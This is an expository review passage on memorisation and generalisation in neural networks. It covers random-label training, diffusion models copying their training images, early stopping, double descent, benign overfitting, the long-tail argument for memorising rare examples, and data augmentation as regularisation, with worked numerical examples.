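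With random labels, training took roughly 34.7 + 75,000/n epochs for n images, which is about 59 epochs for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. It seems odd that the larger set took fewer epochs, because the images have no common rule that would make one label easier to learn after another.

The result looks less odd when training is measured in steps. With batches of 128 images, an epoch takes n/128 steps, so the formula becomes (34.7n + 75,000)/128. The constant term is a start-up period of about 590 steps, whatever the size of the training set, and the other term amounts to about 35 presentations of each image. A larger set spreads the start-up period over more images, but the total still rises from about 1,400 steps to about 14,000. The start-up constant b was also nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, as one would expect if the start-up period were general. Attri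 and Guth leave the mechanism open. With random pixels, the advantage of larger sets disappeared when they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the amount of data.

Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with noisy data needing more epochs as the training set grew. The two studies differ in architecture, in the kind of noise and in the accuracy they required, and it isn't clear which difference matters. In both, larger sets took more steps to memorise, and a network's capacity limited how much it could memorise. Attri and Guth's networks needed about three times the width, and so roughly nine times as many weights, to memorise 16 times as many randomly labelled images.

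When the data does follow a rule, adding examples can reduce the number of training steps a network needs to fit the training set. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small language-model-style networks to compare two five-letter strings by producing a table of 36 numbers. A fixed formula computes each inner entry from three neighbouring entries and the two letters concerned, and an answer counted only if all 36 numbers were right. Around the training-set size at which the networks began to solve new cases, adding examples reduced the number of steps they needed to get 98% of the training set right. A partly learned rule already covers many training examples, so fewer remain to be memorised.

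To separate learning the rule from memorisation, So and colleagues added four random bits to each answer. No rule predicts these bits, so the network has to memorise them. With small training sets, it learned the tables and the random bits at about the same pace. With larger sets, it learned the tables first, although they are much longer than the random bits. Early in training, accuracy on the training tables was roughly accuracy on new tables plus accuracy on the random bits, as if the rule and memorisation each contributed a share. The network took longer to memorise the bits as the training set grew.

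Generalisation was fastest at an intermediate training-set size. With larger sets, networks still learned to solve new cases but needed more steps, whereas extra data caused no such slowdown in a comparison task, multiplying three-digit numbers. Chance correlations may partly explain this. So and colleagues studied a simpler rule in which a cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Over all possible rows, neither neighbour alone predicts the result, but in a small sample one of them will be weakly correlated with it by accident, which seems to help the network start learning. When So and colleagues deliberately built such biases into the training data, the networks learned the rule sooner, as measured on unbiased data. Chance correlations harm a least-squares fit to noisy labels, but they can speed up learning when the labels follow an exact rule.

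### Image generators that return their training images

Memorisation is easier to see in a model that produces images, because one can look for copies of training images in its output. In a diffusion model, the most common kind, the training program adds random noise to each training image and the network learns to estimate the original. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

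A diffusion model that minimises its training loss exactly can only return its training images. The model learns to estimate an original from a noisy copy. Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, 0 and 10, and the network is given a noisy value of 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, either number could be the original, and the best estimate is a weighted average, 4.75. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the original was almost certainly 0, and the best estimate is 0.0005. As the noise shrinks during generation, every sample therefore ends at 0 or 10, even if 4 is an ordinary value in the source of the data. A classifier, by contrast, may fit every training label and still predict well.

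The effect of sample size can be calculated for a much simpler generator. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, study a linear model that estimates the covariance matrix of n training samples and draws new samples from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance. They measure memorisation by the overlap between a generated sample and the training sample closest to it in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. With a single training sample the overlap is 1. For larger n it is approximately

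overlap ≈ √(2 log n / (n(1 + σ²)))

Here σ² is a constant that the model adds to every variance as regularisation. The formula holds for Gaussian data when the dimension d goes to infinity first and n becomes large afterwards, so there are always far fewer samples than dimensions. It arises because the training samples are almost at right angles to each other in so many dimensions. With σ² = 0, a generated sample is a random mixture of them, and its overlap with any one of them is the size of a standard Gaussian number divided by √n. The largest of n standard Gaussian numbers is about √(2 log n), so the largest overlap is about 0.30 for 100 samples, 0.12 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000.

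The formula describes a linear model, which can only mix its training samples, so it greatly understates how much a large network can memorise. For 2,048 samples, the formula gives an overlap of 0.09. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained a diffusion model with half a billion weights on 2,048 CIFAR-10 photographs, and by the end of training all the images it generated were near-exact copies of those photographs.

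As the training set grows, diffusion models can switch abruptly from copying training images to generating new ones. Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on maps of hydrogen gas from simulated universes. They counted a generated map as memorised if it was closer to some training map than 95% of training maps are to their own nearest neighbour. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 maps, the share of novel maps rose from 0.338 to 1 for a medium-sized network and from 0.174 to 0.836 for a larger one. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, also found that larger networks needed more training images to make this switch, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches.

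Every network in the cosmology experiment trained for 200,000 steps with batches of 32, which means 12,500 passes through 512 maps but only 6,250 through 1,024. Some of the change between those two sizes may therefore come from less repetition. Pure noise would also get a high novelty score, so a score of 1 does not show that the maps are good. Fresh maps from the simulator would score about 0.95, because roughly one in 20 would fall within the threshold by chance. A related model trained on 1,024 maps no longer produced copies, but its maps lacked about a third of the large-scale structure. Maps from a network trained on only 64 examples had nearly the right statistics because they were copies of real ones. Copying still did harm when Pan and Kern estimated the density of matter from generated maps. Their 68% intervals contained the true value for only 9 of 32 simulated universes, compared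 with 27 for real maps.

### When copying starts and when to stop

The number of training images and how often each is repeated can both change how much a model memorises, so separating their effects requires following the model during training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, using sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

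Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. The model began to produce copies of its training images after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Between these two points, it generated good images that were not copies. By these figures, the interval disappears at around 330 training images, and with fewer than that, copying starts before the images are good. Wider networks reached both points sooner, by about the same factor, so the number of images at which the interval disappears hardly changed.

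Repetition alone does not seem to explain when copying starts, although at its onset each image had appeared about equally often in all the larger sets. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set in every step, so each image appeared once per step, whatever the size of the set. Larger sets still delayed copying in proportion to n. The linear example with one wrong label suggests that this happens because the details of a single image contribute only 1/n of the average gradient, so fitting them takes a number of steps proportional to n. Favero and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a simplified model of network training.

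Favero and colleagues also found the proportional delay on CIFAR-10 and in a diffusion model for text. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) confirmed it on CIFAR-10 for several batch sizes. Favero and colleagues also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from both using the same starting noise. Until copying began, the two models produced nearly identical faces, although they had no training image in common. After that, each model's images drifted towards its own training set. What a model learns therefore depends mostly on the source of the data until copying begins, and mostly on the particular sample after that.

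Training should therefore stop early, with a limit on the number of steps that grows with the training set. A limit that is safe for 10,000 images may be ten times too long for 1,000. Favero and colleagues stopped a model trained on 16,384 photographs at the onset of copying and found no copies among the images it generated. Copying never begins if the training set is large enough relative to the number of weights, and for very large sets it would begin only after more steps than any realistic training run.

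Finding the right moment to stop training is harder. In the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, the loss on held-out images began to rise some time before copies appeared, which would make it a useful warning. But Sule and colleagues trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and saw the held-out loss fall throughout, even as the share of copies reached 100% for every set except the largest. They propose watching the curvature of the loss instead, which measures how sharply the loss's slope changes as the input changes. The average curvatures for training and held-out images stay close until copying increases sharply, so training would stop when the two averages separate. The usual image-quality scores are no substitute because, as Marion and Wu point out, they compare the generated collection with a collection of real images, and a set of copies closely resembles real images. Checking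 generated images against the training set remains the most direct test, although it takes more computation.

An image generator may memorise typical training examples before unusual ones. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial data built from known rules first learned the rules and produced valid new examples, and then tended to memorise typical examples. Fragments of training examples appeared in the output before complete ones did. With the mislabelled digits, by contrast, the network had to memorise the exceptions. However, the two experiments measure different things, because a classifier has memorised an exception once it gives its training label, whereas a generator has to produce the whole example from noise.

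Stopping early cannot make up for a training set that is too small. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. With a large training set, the model learned all the levels before it began copying training sequences. With a moderate one, it had learned only the lowest levels by then, so even at the best stopping point its new sequences still broke the higher-level rules.

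## Can a network memorise its training set and still predict well?

A network can fit every training label and still predict well. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. It reached 100% training accuracy and classified about 86% of the test images correctly, although it could also fit random labels. But many people expect a large network to predict badly when it has only a few hundred examples, and learning theory seems to support them.

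### The argument from capacity

Learning theorists often measure a model's capacity by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that models of one type can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any set of four points has at least one division that no line can make. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

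If a type of model has a VC dimension much smaller than the number of training examples, every model of that type very probably has a test error close to its training error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit on the gap is √(VC dimension / number of examples), which is 0.1 for straight lines that classify 300 points in a plane. A network that can fit any labels on its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the formula gives 1 or more. Two error rates cannot differ by more than 1, so this limit, like the one from Rademacher complexity, does not exclude any possible gap.

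The theorem covers the worst model of each type, and training need not arrive at the worst one, so the missing guarantee does not predict failure, as the common claim assumes. As *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains, the random-label experiments show that these limits are loose, not that they are wrong. But *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that for almost any problem with two clearly separated classes, there is a network with roughly √n weights that fits all n training examples and generalises badly. How well a network predicts therefore depends on which of the many possible fits training finds.

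### 116 small data sets

In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets* (2018), Olson, Wyner and Berk tested large networks on 116 data sets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection covering fields such as agriculture, credit scoring and health. The median data set had 601 training examples, and the smallest had 10. Every network had ten hidden layers of 100 units and trained for 200 epochs with the same settings. The networks had an average of 155 weights per training example, and most reached 100% training accuracy within a few dozen epochs.

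Olson and colleagues compared the networks with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees grown with some randomness. Random forests had been the most accurate method in an earlier comparison of many classifiers on the same collection, but that comparison did not include networks with many layers. In cross-validation, the forest beat the plain network on 72 of the 116 data sets, but its average lead was only 2.4 percentage points. Its lead over a network trained with dropout was 1.5 points. On one data set, monks-2, the network reached 90.3% accuracy and the forest 62.9%, which is worse than always choosing the more common class (65.0%).

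So the networks' accuracy did not collapse, even without dropout, but memorising may still have reduced it. They came closest to matching the forests on data sets with little label noise, and Olson and colleagues did not try smaller networks or early stopping, either of which might have improved predictions.

Olson and colleagues' explanation is that a large network works rather like a random forest. Its output is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, so one can split it into smaller sums that add up to the same output. They looked for splits in which every part used at most half of the units and still classified all training examples correctly. In a simulated problem with 400 training points, they found eight such sub-networks. Each classified 79% to 82% of new points correctly, compared with 85% for the full network. The sub-networks' errors had an average correlation of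 0.6. By the formula for correlated measurements, averaging eight quantities with that correlation leaves 65% of the variance of a single one.

The sub-networks' errors were also only weakly correlated on the real data sets (about 0.25 for one based on noughts and crosses). But on some data sets the best sub-network predicted better than the whole network, so averaging can't be the full explanation. Olson and colleagues leave open why training produces sub-networks with such different errors.

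### Double descent

The least-squares example with 50 input variables shows how a model can fit noisy labels and still be useful. With fewer than 50 training examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs.

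Suppose the 50 inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and the true weighted sum has variance 5. With d inputs and fewer than d − 1 examples, the excess risk is

excess risk = n / (d − n − 1) + 5 · (1 − n/d)

The first term comes from the noise and is the earlier formula with n and d swapped. The second term is the part of the true pattern that the model misses because n examples cover only n of the 50 directions. With more than 51 examples, the second term is zero and the earlier formula applies.

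| Examples (n) | Excess risk from noise | Excess risk from missed directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 4.26 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 2.50 | 3.54 |
| 40 | 4.44 | 1.00 | 5.44 |
| 48 | 48 | 0.20 | 48.2 |
| 52 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 5.56 | 0 | 5.56 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |

The model predicts better with 25 training examples than with 60, even though it fits all of the noise with 25 and only five sixths of it with 60. Nakkiran calls this pattern sample-wise double descent because the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the training set grows.

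The same thing can happen when the number of examples is fixed and the model grows:

1. With far fewer weights than examples, the model cannot fit the noise in each label separately, so much of the noise averages out. Extra weights at first help it to fit the real pattern.
2. When the number of weights is about equal to the number of examples, the model can only just fit every label. It has almost no choice of solution, so the noise produces very large weights, as it does in least squares with 50 inputs and barely more than 50 examples.
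3. With still more weights, many solutions fit the labels, and training can find one with small weights. The error then falls again.

The interpolation threshold is the point at which the model can first fit every training label. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed the peak in test error using 10,000 handwritten digits and a network with a fixed, random first layer. With 10,000 random features, the network was useless as a classifier and its weights were at their largest. With many more features, its test error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak.

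In a network with several outputs, each training example sets one condition per output. Belkin and colleagues trained all the weights of a small network on 4,000 digits in ten classes, so the threshold for fitting the training set was near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. By the same count, fitting ImageNet would take about a billion weights, and many networks trained on it may have fewer.

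The number of weights is only a rough guide to how many examples a network can fit, because training may not use them all. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) instead use effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. It grows with the number of epochs as well as with the size of the network, and they found that the error could also peak and fall again during a single training run. Augmentation can move the peak, and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, reports that changing the optimiser, the number of examples or the amount of label noise can move it too.

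Many practitioners never see a peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that early stopping and similar measures tend to remove it, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show one.

### Network size, starting weights and stopping time

Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out how the error of a linear network changes during training. They divided the weights into directions that gradient descent learns independently. If λ measures how much the training inputs vary along one direction and t is the training time, the average squared error of the weight in that direction is

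(w² + s²) · e^(−2λt) + (v/λ) · (1 − e^(−λt))²

Here w² and s² are the average squares of the true and starting weights, and v is the noise variance. The first term shrinks as the network learns the pattern, and the second grows as it fits the noise.

With w² = 1, s² = 0 and v = 0.2, the error in a direction with λ = 1 falls from 1 to 0.18 by t = 3, then settles at 0.2. In a direction with λ = 0.01, the error is still 0.96 at t = 3 but eventually rises to 20. Stopping at t = 3 therefore removes most of the error in the first direction and avoids the large increase in the second.

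Training doesn't change the weights in directions where λ is zero, because no training input varies in those directions. Advani and colleagues call these directions the frozen subspace. A larger network has more of them, and training also amplifies noise less in its other directions. Training to the end multiplies the noise by at most 1/λ, so the limit is highest where λ is smallest. For random inputs scaled to a length of about 1, the smallest non-zero λ is close to zero when there are as many weights as examples. It is about 0.09 with twice as many weights as examples, which limits the multiplier to about 12, and about 0.6 with 20 times as many, which limits it to about 1.7.

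The frozen directions are also why large networks should start with small weights. Training never corrects a random starting weight in such a direction. With half as many examples as weights, about half of the variance of the starting weights remains in the test error. With more examples than weights, this contribution disappears if training lasts long enough.

Advani and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks on 300 examples produced by another network with 30 hidden units. Noise made up half the variance of the labels. The trained networks had up to 16,326 hidden units, and only their output weights were trainable. When training stopped at the best point for each network, the largest network predicted best. When training ran much longer, the best network had only about 60 hidden units. With little noise, however, the largest network was best even without early stopping. So with the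 same number of examples, whether a large network needed early stopping depended on the noise.

### When fitting noise does no harm

A model can fit a wrong label without spoiling its other predictions if it spreads the error over many unimportant features. Suppose one training label is too high by 1, and the model has k irrelevant features that are each +1 or −1 at random. The minimum-norm solution gives every feature a weight of size 1/k, with signs that make the k contributions sum to 1 on that training example. On a new example, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 1/√k, which is 1 for a single feature and 0.01 for 10,000.

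The true pattern must not be spread out like this, or the model would lose it too. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, prove when a minimum-norm solution can fit all the noise and still predict almost as well as possible. They rank the directions by how much the inputs vary along them. The first k are the important ones, and R is the effective number of the rest:

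R = (sum of their variances)² / (sum of their squared variances)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, R is simply their number. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

noise variance · (k/n + n/R)

to the test error. Overfitting is therefore harmless, or benign, only if there are far fewer important directions than examples and far more unimportant ones. The unimportant directions must also have a small total variance compared with n, so that they don't absorb the true pattern.

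Suppose there are 100 examples, one useful feature with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 10,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.001 each. If the label noise has variance 1, the model fits every noisy label, but its excess risk is only about 0.03. With 200 irrelevant features and the same total variance, the excess risk is about 1.

Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because it assumes the inputs are built from independent components. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), whether benign overfitting occurs can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian, at least for solutions that minimise other measures of the size of the weights.

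Experiments with real networks are less encouraging. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) studies how overfitting changes as the training set grows while the kind of input stays the same. Overfitting is benign if the excess error disappears, tempered if it levels off above zero, and catastrophic if predictions become arbitrarily bad. For example, copying the label of the nearest training example leads to tempered overfitting. If the classes are well separated but 10% of the training labels are wrong, this method mislabels about 10% of new cases, however large the training set is.

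Networks trained until they fitted every label also showed tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues flipped some of the labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, and tested the networks on correctly labelled images. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels and did not approach zero as the training set grew. With the larger training sets, it rose by about one percentage point for each additional percentage point of flipped labels. On a task with photographed digits, early stopping brought the error close to zero despite the wrong labels. All their data sets were small or moderate in size, and much larger networks and data sets might behave differently.

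### Rare cases

Memorising can even be necessary for predicting well. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the fact that categories often contain many rare types. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species in many poses and surroundings. If a type occurs only once in the training set and the other images don't reveal its label, a network has to memorise that image to get similar ones right.

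Memorising an example is worthwhile if its type is likely to occur again. When a type appears only once among n training examples, the network can't tell whether its true frequency is about 1 in n or so low that it will never come back, so the best strategy is to memorise the example in either case. It is also worth memorising an example that might be mislabelled, as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other. If the training set has many other examples of the type, the network can learn the correct label from them, and memorising a wrong one can only do harm.

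Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common type is a tenth as frequent as the first. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. Each of these 8,500 types makes up about one in 106,000 new cases on average, so together they make up about 8%. With ten equally common classes, guessing is right a tenth of the time, so a learner that doesn't memorise these single examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest possible error is about 15%.

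Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each on a random 70% of the training images. For 32% of the ImageNet images, networks trained with the image were at least 30 percentage points more accurate on it than networks trained without it. Removing these memorised images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised images, which included mislabelled ones, were therefore slightly more useful than average.

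In their second test, on CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

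Some of these pairs are less interesting than they seem, because Feldman and Zhang found that the strongest effects, above 40 points, almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the effects were weaker. Feldman and Zhang also chose the training images by their effect on these same test images, so the loss on a new test set would probably be smaller. The effect also depends on the data, since MNIST, which has many similar examples of each digit, had only 35 such pairs.

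Later surveys add that memorising rare examples does not always improve predictions. *SoK* (2023) notes that networks memorise useless and mislabelled examples along with useful ones, and that memorising some examples does not improve any test prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions how well the theoretical results apply to typical data sets.

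### When memorising becomes overfitting

The most important factor is label noise. If nearly all the labels are correct, a network can fit them exactly with little harm to its predictions, and memorising rare cases may help. If many are wrong, a network that fits them all will usually repeat some of the errors on new cases, even if the training set is large.

A wrong label does more harm when there are few examples per pattern, because there are few correct labels to counter it. Having few examples can also lead to errors when every label is correct. If the only photograph of a husky in the training set was taken in snow, a network may fit it by associating the snow with the label, and then fail on huskies indoors. To recognise huskies, the network needs more examples or other information about which differences between images don't matter, and ignoring the photograph would provide neither.

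Fitted noise adds most to the test error near the interpolation threshold. In the least-squares example, the noise adds about 50 times its variance to the test error with 52 examples, but only about as much as its variance with 25 or 100. A small, noisy data set is therefore most at risk when the network can only just fit it and training continues until it does. A smaller network, a much larger one with small starting weights, and earlier stopping can each reduce the error, but with noisy labels the larger network usually needs early stopping as well.

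## How does training on altered inputs restrain a network?

A network trained with augmentation gains little from fitting one exact version of an input, because its loss is an average over altered versions. The averaged loss for mirrored images extends to any random alteration:

augmented loss = average over g of ℓ(w, (gx, y))

Here g is a randomly chosen alteration, such as a mirror flip or a particular pattern of noise, and gx is the altered input. For squared error, we can work out exactly what the alterations add to the ordinary loss.

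### Noise in the inputs of a linear model

Suppose a linear model predicts w·x, the sum of each input times its weight. If we add an independent random number with mean zero and variance s² to each input, the prediction becomes w·x + w·e, where e is the list of these numbers.

1. The squared error is (w·x + w·e − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·e) + (w·e)².
2. The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on the input or the label.
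3. In the last term, products of two different noise values also average to zero, and each squared noise value averages s². This leaves s² times the sum of the squared weights.

The result is

augmented loss = ordinary loss + s² · (w₁² + … + w_d²)

The added term is a ridge penalty, so training on noisy inputs is equivalent to training on clean inputs while pulling the weights towards zero. For example, if a model has a single weight of 3, an input of 2 and a label of 6, the ordinary loss is zero. If the noise adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25 and the output is 7.5 or 4.5. The squared error is 2.25 either way, which matches the formula's 0.25 · 3². With this noise, the best weight is about 2.82 instead of 3.

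The penalty shrinks some weights far more than others. Let λ be the variance of the training inputs along one direction, and ŵ the least-squares weight for that direction. Changing the weight from ŵ to w raises the ordinary loss by λ(w − ŵ)² and makes the penalty s²w². Their sum is smallest at

w = ŵ · λ/(λ + s²)

With s² = 0.25, a direction with variance 1 keeps 80% of its fitted weight, and a direction with variance 0.01 keeps about 4%.

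Input noise most strongly shrinks the weights that a small sample estimates worst. In the least-squares example with 50 inputs, these weights belong to combinations of inputs that hardly vary in the sample. Suppose such a combination has a true variance of 1 but a variance of only 0.01 among 60 training examples. Label noise with variance 1 then gives its weight a variance of 1/(60 · 0.01), which adds 1.67 to the test error. Input noise with s² = 0.25 reduces this to about 0.002. It also removes 96% of the true weight, but if the true weighted sum has variance 5 spread over 50 inputs, this adds only about 0.09 to the test error.

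The next table shows the excess risk for the whole example, with 50 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. The figures for input noise use the standard approximation for large n and d.

| Examples (n) | Least squares | Input noise: from label noise | Input noise: from lost signal | Input noise: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.54 | 0.52 | 2.62 | 3.13 |
| 52 | 50 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| 60 | 5.56 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.49 |
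| 100 | 1.02 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Input noise removes the peak near 50 examples. With 1,000 examples, the same noise makes the excess risk nearly five times as large, because it still shrinks the weights even though there is now enough data to estimate them well. The best noise variance in this example is 10/n, where n is the number of training examples, which gives 0.17 for 60 examples and 0.01 for 1,000. An alteration that suits a small training set can therefore be too strong for a larger one.

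### Noise in a nonlinear network

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the corresponding penalty for networks. For small noise, the change in a network's output depends on the output's slopes with respect to the inputs and on its curvature. Averaging the squared error over the noise adds two terms to the loss, one of which is s² times the sum of the squared slopes. In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so this term is the ridge penalty again.

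The other term multiplies the curvature by the prediction error. It can be negative, so a program that minimised the two terms directly could lower the loss without limit. Bishop shows that this term is negligible once training reaches its minimum, where the output is close to the average label for each input and the errors cancel. For a classifier that outputs a probability p, he obtains a similar penalty, with each squared slope divided by p(1 − p).

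For networks, the equivalence is only approximate, and its derivation needs three assumptions that the linear result does not: the noise is weak, the data set is large, and the network is flexible enough to output the average label for each input.

With few examples, a very flexible network may also avoid the penalty, because the penalty depends only on the slopes at the training inputs. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 have labels 0 and 1. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between them fits both labels and has no slope at either input. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would almost never carry an input across the jump, so it would hardly raise the loss, even if one of the labels were wrong. Noise can rule out such a solution only if it is strong enough to bring altered versions of different examples close together. Weaker noise may still help in practice, since gradient descent may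 not arrive at a function with such sharp jumps.

### A formula for any alteration

The linear derivation also works for alterations other than noise. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, study networks in which training changes only the last layer. The earlier layers turn each input into a list of features and stay fixed. If the alteration keeps the label, the loss for one example is

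augmented loss = (y − w·μ)² + wᵀΛw

Here μ is the average of the features over all altered versions of the input, and Λ is their covariance matrix, which describes how far and in which directions the alteration moves the features. The second term is the variance of the network's prediction across the altered versions. Training therefore fits the prediction from the average features to the label and penalises differences between the predictions for different versions. For noise added directly to the inputs of a linear model, μ is the original input and Λ has s² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

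Most alterations change some features much more than others, so the penalty affects the weights unevenly. For example, mirroring the row of pixels (3, 7, 1) gives (1, 7, 3), and the average of the two rows is (2, 7, 2). The predictions for the two rows are w₁ − w₃ above and below the prediction for their average, so the penalty is (w₁ − w₃)². This pulls w₁ and w₃ towards each other and doesn't affect w₂.

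Morisset and colleagues conclude that augmentation can do better than a plain ridge penalty if it moves the features a lot in directions that barely help predict the label and only slightly in directions that help more. Randomly changing the colours in photographs meets this condition if the task is to tell cars from bicycles, but if the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, it penalises colour, the most useful feature.

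An alteration can also shift the average input away from the original. The network then trains on shifted inputs but has to make predictions from unshifted ones. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of doubling every input. A linear model trained this way has weights half as large as they should be, so it predicts half the correct value on ordinary inputs. That is a large bias if the task is to predict a price, but the predictions don't change in two-class classification, where only the sign of the output matters. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that a shifted average does little harm to such a classifier as long as the alteration preserves the sign of the useful feature and changes that feature independently of the others.

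### Does lower variance always mean more bias?

In the table above, input noise reduces the error from label noise but adds error from lost signal, and stronger noise would increase the second error. When a linear model can represent the true function, bias always rises with the strength of the penalty. Morisset and colleagues found a different pattern when the model could not represent the true function. They generated labels with one random network and fitted them using the features of another, then altered the data considerably by replacing randomly chosen inputs with noise. As they gave the altered inputs more weight in the loss, the variance fell and the bias stayed about the same. The bias rose markedly only when the augmentation was unrealistically strong.

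They attribute this to the mismatch between the two networks, which already causes a large bias, so the bias that augmentation adds makes little difference. The test error was also lower with augmentation at every strength of ordinary ridge penalty they tried, from 0.01 to 1, so tuning the penalty alone within that range could not match the lowest error reached with augmentation.

They also tested the formula on handwritten digits, reconstructing a missing square of 25 pixels from the other 759. With few training images, adding noise, masking pixels and replacing pixels with noise all reduced the test error, mainly by lowering the variance. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the ridge penalty was fixed at 0.001 and a better-tuned penalty might have given some of the same benefit.

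### How alterations change the spectrum

The spectrum of a data set is the list of its variances along uncorrelated directions. Lin and colleagues show that, for a linear model, an alteration that leaves the average input unchanged acts like a fixed ridge penalty on data with a different spectrum. In the simplest case, each variance in the spectrum is replaced by r, its ratio to the variance that the alteration adds in that direction, and the model keeps a fraction r/(r + 1) of the fitted weight. For noise with s² = 0.25, r is 4 in a direction with variance 1 and 0.04 in a direction with variance 0.01, so the model keeps 80% and 4% of the weight, as found earlier.

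Suppose the program instead masks the inputs, setting each one to zero with probability 0.2 and dividing the rest by 0.8 to keep the average unchanged. This adds noise to each input, with a variance equal to a quarter of the input's mean square, so r is 4 for uncorrelated inputs centred on zero, whatever their variance. The model then keeps 80% of the weight in both directions. In effect, masking gives every input the same variance, which Lin and colleagues call isotropising the data.

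That can do great harm when a model has many more inputs than examples. The earlier example of harmless overfitting had 100 training examples, one useful feature and 10,000 irrelevant ones with much smaller variance. The minimum-norm solution had an excess risk of only about 0.03. Masking makes the useful feature one of 10,001 equal features, and 100 examples recover only about 1% of its weight. The excess risk rises to about 1, as high as if the model ignored the feature altogether.

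Making the masking weaker doesn't solve the problem. Lin and colleagues prove that as an alteration's strength approaches zero, the solution need not approach the one found without augmentation. Very weak noise recovers the minimum-norm solution, but very weak masking gives a different solution that fits the same labels but no longer benefits from the original differences in variance. This result describes the minimum of the augmented loss, which gradient descent might take impractically long to reach when the masking is very weak.

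In their simulations, noise and masking did about equally well when all inputs had the same variance. When the variances were unequal, well-tuned noise gave better predictions. But noise needed careful tuning in regression, whereas masking gave similar results over a wide range of strengths, possibly because its effect adjusts to the scale of the inputs.

A better choice of alteration can reduce variance with less bias. One way is to mask irrelevant features more often than useful ones, but this requires knowing which are which. Lin and colleagues also designed an alteration that rotates each input by a fixed angle in randomly chosen planes. This adds the least variance in the directions where the data already vary most, so it preserves the large-variance features that masking obscures. They prove that with enough inputs, the bias is of the same order as least squares, and the variance is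 at most of the order of a ridge model's.

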